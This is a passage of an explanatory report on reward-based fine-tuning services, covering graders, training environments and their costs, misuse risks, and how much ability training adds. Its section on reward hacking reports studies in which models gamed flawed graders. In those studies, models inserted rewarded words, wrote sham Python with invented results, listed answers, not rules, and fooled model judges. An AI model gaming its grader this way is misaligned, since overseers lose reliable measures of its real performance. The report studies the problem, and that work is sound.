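All of this assumes that errors are random, with every wrong attempt equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that the 10% of wrong answers that pass are all of one kind, which always passes. Its average advantage is then about +2.5, slightly more than that of a right answer, and it makes up 9.5% of attempts, almost twice the share of right answers. The false-pass rate is unchanged, but training now favours the mistake over the right answer.

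### Reward hacking

Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model learns what the grader rewards instead of what the customer wanted. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied it in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by planting errors in an otherwise correct grader. The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with a correct grader raised their accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

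In one set of experiments, the grader passed any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly continued to reason properly, but accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a Python program and then invent a result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded habit occurs before training and whether it tends to accompany right or wrong answers.

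A customer cannot use the grader's initial error rate to predict how training will turn out. When Egashira and colleagues used a grader that also accepted answers close to the correct one, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, and learning stalled. They then halved the accepted range, so that only answers on one side of the correct value passed. The stricter grader made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse model.

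Wrongly rejecting right answers did less damage. When one grader rejected everything in English, one model switched to Chinese and then learned to do the sums, while the other added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. The models were small and the grading errors were artificial, but the results show how easily models can learn to exploit a gap in a grader.

Models also exploit grading errors that nobody planted. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to work out a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The grader checked only whether the output assigned each train the right direction. Trained models stopped looking for rules and listed the direction of every train. This shortcut disappeared when the grader also checked the output on equivalent versions of the problem.

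Greenblatt saw a milder case when he used OpenAI's service to train o4-mini to write jokes about AI. The reward was a score for relevance multiplied by a score for humour, with a penalty for excessive length. After training on 300 topics, the model wrote jokes crammed with topical terms, including one about machine ethics that named six ethical frameworks in a single sentence. Greenblatt didn't find the jokes very funny. He thinks the grader counted such lists as highly relevant, which is plausible, but he didn't test this by training with a different relevance score. The reward rose only slightly, and the run had not quite finished when he described it.

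Graders that pass some wrong answers don't always lead to hacking. Zhang trained small models with MBPP's original three or so tests per problem and compared them with models trained on a much larger set of tests. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the false passes went to code that was really wrong. Yet the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the models already made the same mistakes before training. The runs lasted only 400 steps, so weak tests could still become a problem with longer training or larger models.

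To detect hacking, OpenAI advises customers to compare the grader's scores with grades from human experts. If the grader's scores rise and the experts' grades don't, the model is exploiting the grader. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct grader on some steps could also prevent most of the damage. Every tenth step was enough in the cases where learning had stalled, but where accuracy had collapsed, they needed it on every second step. Both methods require more reliable judgment than the original grader provides, so a customer who lacks expertise may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

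### Do wrongdoers lack good graders?

Some people find it reassuring that anyone who wants to train a model for harm faces the same difficulty. A bad grader would produce a model that scores well but can't do the harmful task.

This offers little reassurance about software, because a computer can run a program and record what it does, and anyone can download large test suites. Improving a weak suite can also be cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. The wrongdoer may not even need a grader for harmful tasks, since ordinary programming tasks train many of the same skills.

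A model grader may present a small obstacle, because models can refuse to grade answers as well as to give them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade answers in safety tests, and the model refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. Refusals are less of an obstacle with open-weight models.

The objection is stronger where only a laboratory experiment can show whether an attempt succeeded, but a case published in 2022 shows that a rough substitute for the experiment may already exist. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases, had software that generated candidate molecules and scored them. Its researchers normally used toxicity data to steer the software away from dangerous substances. While preparing a talk for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina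 and Sean Ekins made the software reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software produced some 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The candidates included known chemical weapons and many new substances that the software predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules.

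This was specialised software rather than a language model from a training service, but the lesson about graders still applies. The score already contained the expertise, because drug developers have to predict toxicity to avoid it. Someone who obtains such a score for a legitimate purpose needs to add very little to reverse it.

The case provided no check on the predictions. The known weapons on the list suggest that the score measured something real, but nobody knows how many of the new candidates were false passes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the work. Both can be right, because a prediction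 can shorten the search without removing the need for experiments.

Predictions are also improving. *From Algorithms to Assets* reports that models trained on large datasets can match or surpass animal tests for specific kinds of toxicity. That weakens the objection, but only for narrow properties on which scientists already have plenty of data. Toxicity is also only one of the things a weapons programme would have to get right.

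### Can stronger models do the grading?

If a capable model could judge any answer, neither customers nor wrongdoers would need much expertise. Model graders already do fairly well on fixed collections of answers. The two model graders in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. In *LexRubric*, the main model grader and the legal experts gave the same verdict on 79% of rubric items. For the business cases, human experts found 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, although its scores correlated only moderately with theirs (0.54).

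Training is a harder test, because it pushes the model towards whatever the grader gets wrong. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests for their Python problems with a model that predicted whether each test would pass:

| Grader during training | Best score on real tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.7 |
| Model with 4 billion parameters | 70.4 |
| Model with 30 billion parameters | 87.1 |
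| The real tests | 90.0 |

With the smaller grader, the true score later fell to 65.2 while the scores the grader gave kept rising. The larger grader nearly matched the real tests. Each model grader had only one run, but the difference between them is large.

Stronger graders help less when the criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training on medical and scientific questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak grader, the share of newly credited rubric points that the model had not earned grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong grader. Yet when other models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those from before training on 78% of the questions. The trained model had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out important faults.

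A strong grader can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against graders that reason before scoring did very well, even according to a larger model used as the reference, partly by writing answers that fooled model graders in general, including those of a popular benchmark. Using several models as graders may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes.

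Many of the graders in these studies were small models, and newer ones will probably do better. Graders are improving fastest on written work where someone can state what a good answer contains. A better grader can judge whether a laboratory plan agrees with published knowledge, but finding out whether the plan works still takes an experiment.

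## Tasks, environments and data the customer must supply

The customer also has to supply tasks for the model to attempt, so that the grader has something to judge. This material, often all called "data", can have three parts with very different costs: prompts that state the tasks, reference facts that the grader uses to check what a result contains, and, for tasks with many steps, tools and something to use them on, such as a copy of a website or a folder of files. The tasks, tools and grader together are called an environment.

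For OpenAI's security questionnaire task, the customer supplies only prompts and reference facts, which consist of verdicts, explanations and a policy document. Each prompt in the sample file is a single question, such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. The model replies in text, so the task doesn't need a simulated environment.

Financial work is harder to set up. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a test from Halluminate, a company that builds environments for finance. The model had to revise a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms changed along the way, and the model had to find the latest instructions without changing clauses that were meant to stay. The prompt for such a task can be short, but someone has to write all the files and emails and make sure they are consistent.

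### Fewer worked answers, more to build

To teach the contract task by supervised fine-tuning, a customer would need complete records of someone doing such work, including every file opened and every edit. In reward-based training, the model produces these records itself, and the customer only has to check the finished contract. *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a page about the company Prime Intellect by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calls this trading computing power for expertise.

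Training on recorded examples doesn't require working software, because the model only imitates the text. A model that learns from its own attempts needs simulated software to act on. It will click buttons and open files in orders nobody planned, and the software has to respond correctly each time. Many copies of the software also have to run at once.

Supervised fine-tuning is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI.

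Customers need only a modest amount of data for simple tasks. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, far below its limits of 50,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. It says that even dozens can be useful if they are high quality.

The tasks also have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore become too easy to be useful as models improve. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that the company's environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to the leading developers. A customer who wants a model for one fixed job can stop adding harder tasks once the model does that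 job well enough.

### What environments cost

The prices below for single tasks and for detailed copies of complex products come from Barber and Denain. The price of a website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Chinese prices come from Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a news report on data suppliers, and are converted at seven yuan to the dollar.

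| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($140 to $430) |
| Record of a complete piece of work (China) | About 10,000 yuan ($1,400) |

At these prices, 300 tasks on one copied website would cost between $80,000 and $620,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks soon cost more than the copy itself. Coding environments more often contain a single task, because preparing a fresh copy of a program costs little.

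Whether this is a lot compared with the cost of computing depends on the length of the attempts. In the earlier example, computing for 10,000 short problems cost $800, or eight cents per problem, so almost any payment to a human author would exceed it. But for long tasks, computing will soon cost a few thousand dollars per task, according to Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. At xAI's price for Grok 4, $15 per million tokens, an attempt of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50, and 320 attempts cost $2,400. A customer who pays that much for computing has little reason to save a few hundred dollars on the task. Mechanize sells such tasks and so benefits from this argument, but the arithmetic is sound if attempts are that long.

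Kourabi and Patel report that by January 2026, more than 35 companies had emerged to sell environments. Most had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Established data companies such as Mercor and Surge also sell environments. The main buyers are the large AI developers, and OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. Halluminate has nine employees, and Wu told Shao that its annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures in dollars. Its customers include four of the top five American developers of closed models, and selling to ordinary companies is not a priority.

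Someone who rents a training service can't easily buy what the leading developers use. Many contracts are exclusive, which makes them four to five times as expensive, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed. Contracts often cost six or seven figures per quarter.

Free environments are also available, including Prime Intellect's open collection, the Environments Hub, and Nvidia's NeMo Gym. Quality varies widely, even among paid products. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Huxiu reports that Chinese AI developers have started measuring whether purchased data improves their models and blacklisting suppliers whose data is messy.

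### What private material contributes

Some companies already own material that nobody else can buy. C3 AI, a business software company, has its own programming framework, the Type System, which does not appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that existing models had a pass rate of 11% on C3's internal coding test when they relied on retrieval alone, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Agents and tools raised this to about 60% for the strongest general models, but each response took around two minutes.

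C3 then trained its own model, Narwhal, for coding, documentation and customer support. The 11% and 60% figures come from models that C3 had not trained, so they don't measure Narwhal's improvement, but they do show that much of the value of private documents is available without training. C3 still had to use training to address the remaining failures and the long wait.

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, also tried the easier options first. It trained adapters, which made the models better at the targeted tasks but worse at others. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) explains that this was a serious problem because research had found that specialised training most harms a model's ability to follow instructions, and a lawyer's request usually comes with instructions about format, jurisdiction and the client's preferences. The company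 also wanted to depend less on other developers' prices and plans.

It therefore retrained all the parameters of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, in several stages. Lorica reports that one stage used a mixture of 200 billion tokens, which included legal, regulatory and news text. Such text can teach the model facts, whereas rewards mainly strengthen what it already does some of the time. Later stages used pairs of better and worse answers and then reward-based training, partly in environments with the company's own search tools. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, give these average scores before and after the whole process:

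| Tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| All benchmarks | 73.0 | 78.5 |

The company ran this comparison itself. The scores combine the effects of every stage, so we can't tell how much the private archive or the rewards contributed. The decline in coding suggests that even this careful approach did not fully prevent losses in other areas.

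The whole project cost an estimated $40 million, including staff, outside suppliers, expert pay and computing for earlier experiments. The final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of that. Senior lawyers spent months writing rubrics full-time, for questions where a good answer might need fifteen components and a plausible one would have only nine. Kardos-Nyheim concludes that the archive and the people who can judge the results are scarcer than computing power. This conclusion suits Thomson Reuters, which has both, but the company's spending is consistent with it.

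The archive alone was not enough, either. The company had used less than a tenth of its content in this training, because staff first had to find the material, check the rights to it and clean it. Kardos-Nyheim thinks the most valuable knowledge is what editors consider and reject between a first draft and the published text, which almost nobody writes down.

### Can models make the tasks themselves?

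In software, they largely can. SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks that Kourabi and Patel describe, started from 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. Its software keeps changes that fix a described problem and come with tests. A language model then works out how to install each program, and the tests run before and after the original programmer's fix. A task counts as valid if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing else breaks. About 5% of the changes (21,336) passed all these checks.

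SWE-smith, a related method, creates tasks without needing an existing fix. A model puts a bug into a working program, and the software keeps the result if at least one test then fails. The bug is known to be repairable because the original program worked. Methods like these produce tens of thousands of tasks. DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

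These methods work because a computer can check every task by running it. When it can't, people have to do more of the work. To train Thomson on political questions, Thomson Reuters asked experts to list contested issues in more than 100 countries. Software then turned the issues into rules for good answers and as many test questions as the company wanted. Staff reviewed some of the rules. For questions resembling lawyers' everyday use of AI, however, Chen and colleagues had experts write the prompts and told them not to use language models.

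Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that developers still relied mainly on human-made material, although some companies were trying to have models write rubrics. The two expected this to work better as models improved. A stronger model can write a more realistic legal question and a better list of points to check, which would make tasks cheaper for small customers in many professions, but it can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

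### Whether a lack of data holds back wrongdoers

The methods just described can turn public programs into tasks with little human work. Cybersecurity text is also plentiful. Lorica reports that Cisco trained a small security model on billions of tokens of it. So for attacks on software, the objection that wrongdoers can't get the data that harmful specialists need is as weak a defence as the lack of a grader.

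Training a model for fraud takes even less preparation, since the model can practise writing convincing messages without any simulated software. But a fraudster lacks reliable evidence of which messages deceive people, and a model grader's scores would only be guesses.

Attacking one organisation's unpublished systems resembles C3's problem, because the model would know little about those systems. A wrongdoer would first have to obtain internal documents, and anyone who has them may already have much of the access they wanted. But private collections do leak. According to Huxiu, a breach at Mercor exposed four terabytes of data.

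The objection is strongest in biology. Kourabi and Patel estimate that one experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for a trivial sum. Many experiments take days. Even at $100 each, testing 320,000 attempts in a laboratory would cost $32 million. Published results often contradict each other, so they are unreliable reference facts. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down, like the editors' judgement at Thomson Reuters.

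This requirement protects some steps better than others. Using public sources and an expert's rubric, a customer could train a model to find relevant papers, explain standard techniques or criticise a written plan. Wallace and colleagues' remark about the expertise behind their biology datasets suggests that a novice would struggle even with this, but a trained biologist might not. Training a model to predict the outcome of new experiments usually requires measurements, though for some questions these are already public, such as the 170,000 protein structures used to train AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

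Robots may also lower the cost of new measurements. Kourabi and Patel describe Medra, a company that plans a laboratory with hundreds of robots to produce biological data for AI developers. They expect slow progress because laboratory automation has been difficult for decades.

A wrongdoer can also benefit from data without having it. When a developer buys environments, trains a model on them and publishes its weights, everyone who downloads the model gets the resulting ability. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments contributed greatly to two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

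### Restricting the most sensitive data

Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the United States should use existing law to stop American data companies from selling to Chinese AI developers, much as it already restricts sales of advanced chips. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The share spent on environments is unknown.

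Dagher is concerned about competition between countries, but a ban could also slow the spread of AI capabilities, because many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters. The delay might be short, because Chinese investors are already funding domestic suppliers. Huxiu reports that one supplier, UniPat, was negotiating in September 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

Proposals for biological data are narrower. Some biosecurity researchers want to leave most of it open and require approval only for a small, especially dangerous part, such as new measurements of how genetic changes affect a virus's ability to spread. The best argument for this is that a wrongdoer can't cheaply repeat the experiments. Few legitimate users of biological data need these measurements, and a committee could control access before publication, while only a few people have the data.

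Critics can answer that those few include vaccine developers and people who monitor outbreaks, and that waiting for approval could delay their work when speed matters most. Restrictions also don't affect files that people have already copied. A state or a well-equipped group could run the experiments itself, and cheaper automated laboratories would make that easier.

These objections are strongest against restricting data that is already published. Restricting unpublished measurements could deny small groups both the examples and the reference facts they would need to train a specialist model. It would not remove anything a model had learned from earlier publications. Developers have to address that separately, when they choose the original training data.

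## How much ability the training adds

Even with a training service, a grader and suitable tasks, a customer's results depend on what the starting model can do. The training needs some successes to build on, so OpenAI warns customers against tasks the model never gets right.

### The chance of a first success

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

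1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt (p) | At least one success in 8 | In 64 | In 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 64% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

At a success rate of 2%, about 73% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success. If there is exactly one, its advantage is +7.9, while each failure's is −0.13. The algorithm therefore reinforces that success strongly, and later groups contain more successes. Once the rate reaches 10%, nearly every group contains a success to reinforce, and training can turn a rare success into the usual result.

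At a success rate of 0.01%, a model needs 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once. At Tinker's price for Inkling 2 Small, generating those attempts costs about $10 if each is 1,000 tokens long, and about $10,000 if each is a million tokens long. A customer can therefore start from a much lower success rate on short problems than on long ones.

A success rate of zero is also hard to tell from a low one. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 52% chance of failing 32 attempts in a row. A grader that gives partial scores can also raise a model's success rate from zero, because it rewards the better of two failed attempts.

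### Do rewards create new abilities?

Some researchers think reward-based training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Others think it can create abilities the starting model lacked. Researchers usually test this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only improves reliability, the starting model should catch up with the trained model given enough attempts.

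*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward-based training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

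An example with two problems shows how a model can improve at one attempt and get worse at 64:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training makes the model much better at problem A, but the model can no longer solve problem B, which it used to solve occasionally. This loss barely affects the one-attempt score, but it means the model can solve only one of the two problems, even with many attempts.

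Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training. In one run, the share of training problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. The starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the right answers. The starting model correctly answered 25 of the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics, and it reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. Results were similar in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

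Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts. The stronger model had supplied solutions that the smaller one would not have found. A customer who reaches the limit of reward-based training can therefore get past it with good examples from elsewhere.

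These experiments used fairly small models and the training methods of early 2025. Yue and colleagues suggested that better exploration, or tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many steps, might give a different result.

### Building new skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, replied with an experiment that controlled what the model had learned. They invented 25 ways to transform a string of letters, such as removing repeated letters, and gave each a meaningless name. They first taught a model with eight billion parameters what each transformation does. Then they hid the definitions and asked it to predict the result of applying several in a row, as in `func_16(func_15('abc'))`.

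After the first stage, they compared three kinds of further training. The tests used transformations that had not come up in this further training:

| Further training | Accuracy on two in a row | Accuracy on three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, single transformations | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's correct answers, pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Rewards, pairs | 64% | 27% |

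Reward-based training on pairs thus taught the model to handle longer chains than it had practised. On chains of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. On single transformations and pairs, which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had mostly tested problems on which the starting model had little left to learn.

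The model's new ability to combine skills also carried over to another task, but only if it already knew that task's basics. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. A model that knew the basics scored about 17% on puzzles with three numbers, and 35% after reward-based training on string transformations alone. A model that had never learned the basics failed completely, even after the same training.

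Other experiments show that this does not happen automatically. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills, often scoring above 69%, but almost always failed when a problem required combining two of them. On problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. That matches the first row of the table, because the training contained no combined problems.

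When the training does contain them, ordinary mathematics gives results closer to Yuan and colleagues'. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested the models on chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
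| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These scores are averages over eight attempts at each problem, so some of the gain may come from greater reliability. They still show that the choice of tasks matters a lot, even when the underlying skills are the same.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Rewards taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems only if supervised fine-tuning had first shown it some chains of two. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could solve each problem separately. The researchers noted that this conflicts with the string experiment. The results may differ because the models started with different success rates. Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some pairs before it trained on them, while a model that has never seen a chain may fail every attempt at a chain of three.

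### Gains and losses in the 2026 experiments

Research from 2026 mostly finds that training adds new abilities, but that the loss of others hides them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model became able to solve a noticeable share of the problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, including some from a benchmark outside the training material. As training continued, it lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. When the researchers let the model learn only from problems with no successes in eight attempts, it beat the starting model on difficult benchmarks when each had 256 attempts per problem.

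*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines problems that a model can no longer solve after training. If a model usually takes a wrong approach to a problem and only rarely a right one, ordinary training can erase the right one. The paper recommends that developers report which problems a model has lost as well as its final score. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

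Models usually still fail the hardest problems after reward-based training. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) sorted 30 questions from a mathematics competition by how well a seven-billion-parameter model did on them before training. The average success rates were 22.7% for the easy group, 3.8% for the medium group and zero in 32 attempts for the hard group. After training, the model did much better on the easy questions but still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts. Its average score rose mainly because it improved on questions it could already solve fairly often.

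In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both the gains and the losses. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then continued training it with rewards. Practice on the rare digits at first helped the network recognise a wider range of images, but with long training it forgot the common digits. The more unequal the original data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

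Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. On a mixture of easy and hard problems, the models improved mainly on the easy ones. Hard problems did the most to widen the models' abilities, but too much practice on them damaged performance elsewhere. They think this is why long training has produced new abilities on unfamiliar puzzles, where a model has little to forget. In mathematics and programming, forgetting can cancel the gains.

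*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the more modest view. It concludes that training changed models' answers but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. The result covers only one kind of reasoning, and a model can still gain a useful skill by making better use of representations it already has.

The experiments make it unlikely that a model's starting abilities are an absolute limit on what training can achieve. But they also show that to go beyond those abilities, the trainer has to deliberately choose tasks that combine existing skills, or find a way to get a first success on hard ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes guiding the model through problems where none of its attempts are correct. A customer who uploads a few hundred ordinary tasks should mainly expect greater reliability.

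### Why reliability can matter as much as new ability

Greater reliability can have large effects when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Training could therefore make a model useful for tasks it used to fail, even if it adds no new skill at any single step.

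How much ability the training adds depends largely on whether the user can recognise a right answer. Someone who has automatic tests for a program can ask a model without this training for 64 versions and keep one that passes. If each version has a 2% chance of passing, at least one will pass 73% of the time. Someone who wants a medical code or legal advice usually has no such test and has to rely on the first answer. Training that raises the success rate from 2% to 80% therefore gives that person an ability that repeated attempts could not.

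This weakens both sides of the argument about training services. People who doubt the risk can't dismiss a gain just because the ability was already in the model. But where answers are easy to check, as in much of software, anyone with a grader and enough attempts could have had part of the gain without the training.

### When rewards help after supervised fine-tuning

Customers often begin with supervised fine-tuning and then have to decide whether to add reward-based training. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, published in August 2026, compared the two methods, controlling for task difficulty. It used public data and structured generation, in which the model's output has to follow a set format. It found that headroom, the distance between a model's score and a perfect one, does not by itself make reward-based training worthwhile.

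Models with the same score can gain different amounts from reward-based training, and one possible reason is that the training relies on differences in score within a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose two models both score 40% after supervised fine-tuning, which leaves each with 60 points of headroom. The first succeeds in 40% of its attempts at every problem, while the second always solves four problems out of ten and never solves the other six. Only the first can learn from its attempts, because the second gets identical scores within every group. A customer can find out which case applies before paying for training by having the model attempt each problem several times.

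### What companies report

Most figures on what paying customers gained come from the companies themselves. When OpenAI opened its service for o4-mini in May 2025, it publicised several early users, and VentureBeat listed their results. Microsoft reported a similar result for DraftWise, a legal technology company that trained OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud.

| Company | Task | Reported result | Baseline |
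|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Tax analysis | 39% better accuracy | No starting score |
| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 score of 90% | 86% before |
| Ambience Healthcare | Medical codes | 12 points higher | Physicians |
| Harvey | Finding legal citations | 20% better F1 score | No starting score |
| Milo | Complicated scheduling | 25 points higher | No starting score |
| Runloop | Code for a payment service | 12% better | No starting score |
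| DraftWise | Search for contract drafting | 30% better results | No starting score |

Accordance's 39% improvement is hard to interpret without the starting score. If the model started at 50%, a 39% relative improvement would bring it to 69.5%, while an increase of 39 percentage points would bring it to 89%. The company also said its model beat all leading models on tax benchmarks. That comparison is more useful, but it applies to the models of early 2025.

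SafetyKit reported a smaller but clearer gain, with its F1 score rising from 86% to 90% as measured in production. An F1 score combines the share of flagged items that deserved flagging with the share of offending items the model found. The increase closed a bit more than a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Ambience compared its model with physicians, so its figure shows that the model was useful but not how much the training contributed.

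The results in the table don't show whether the models got worse at anything else. They also come from customers that OpenAI and Microsoft chose to feature, so we can't use them to estimate how often training fails.

In the strongest published case from Tinker, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (*Putting Task Expertise into RL*, 2026) trained a model to translate plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. On BIRD, a benchmark of realistic questions, the trained model scored higher than people, who score 92.96%. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, two leading general models, score in the mid-80s and cost much more to run.

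The team, which worked with Thinking Machines Lab, credits the improvement to a better reward and a training set that experts had checked. The usual grader runs the model's query and compares its result with a reference query's, but two different queries can return the same result by coincidence. For example, "orders in 2025" and "orders since 2025" match if the database ends in 2025. The case fits the earlier evidence that a customer's knowledge of the task often matters more than access to machines. A score on database queries can't show whether the model got worse at other tasks.

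Thinking Machines Lab says that other business customers have trained models that beat leading models at the customers' own tasks, including hardware design, financial judgement and audio analysis.

In the company's investment-analysis test, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps to match what its predecessor reached in 200, and it finished with a higher score. The test measures the value of a better starting model. Both models trained on the same data with the same algorithm, and the company searched for a suitable learning rate for each. It repeated the runs for its own models three times and averaged the results, according to 凤凰网. The older model has less than half as many parameters as the new one and scored 13 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 31 for the new one. The test did not measure general ability after the training.

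Thomson Reuters did publish scores outside its own field, and its model's decline in coding shows why a customer should test for losses.

### Matching the leaders at one kind of task

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives a more detailed picture of how far a specialist can catch up. Cognition, a company that sells an AI programmer, started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that its developer had already trained extensively for coding. Further reward-based training produced SWE-2. These are Cognition's figures from September 2026:

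| Coding test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

The training added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on every test, even though Kimi K3 had already received a lot of similar training. This brought SWE-2 level with or close to the two leading closed models on the first three tests, though it remained about 30 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition also created FrontierCode, so the comparison on that test deserves some caution, but the company had no reason to invent the poor result on Terminal-Bench 4.

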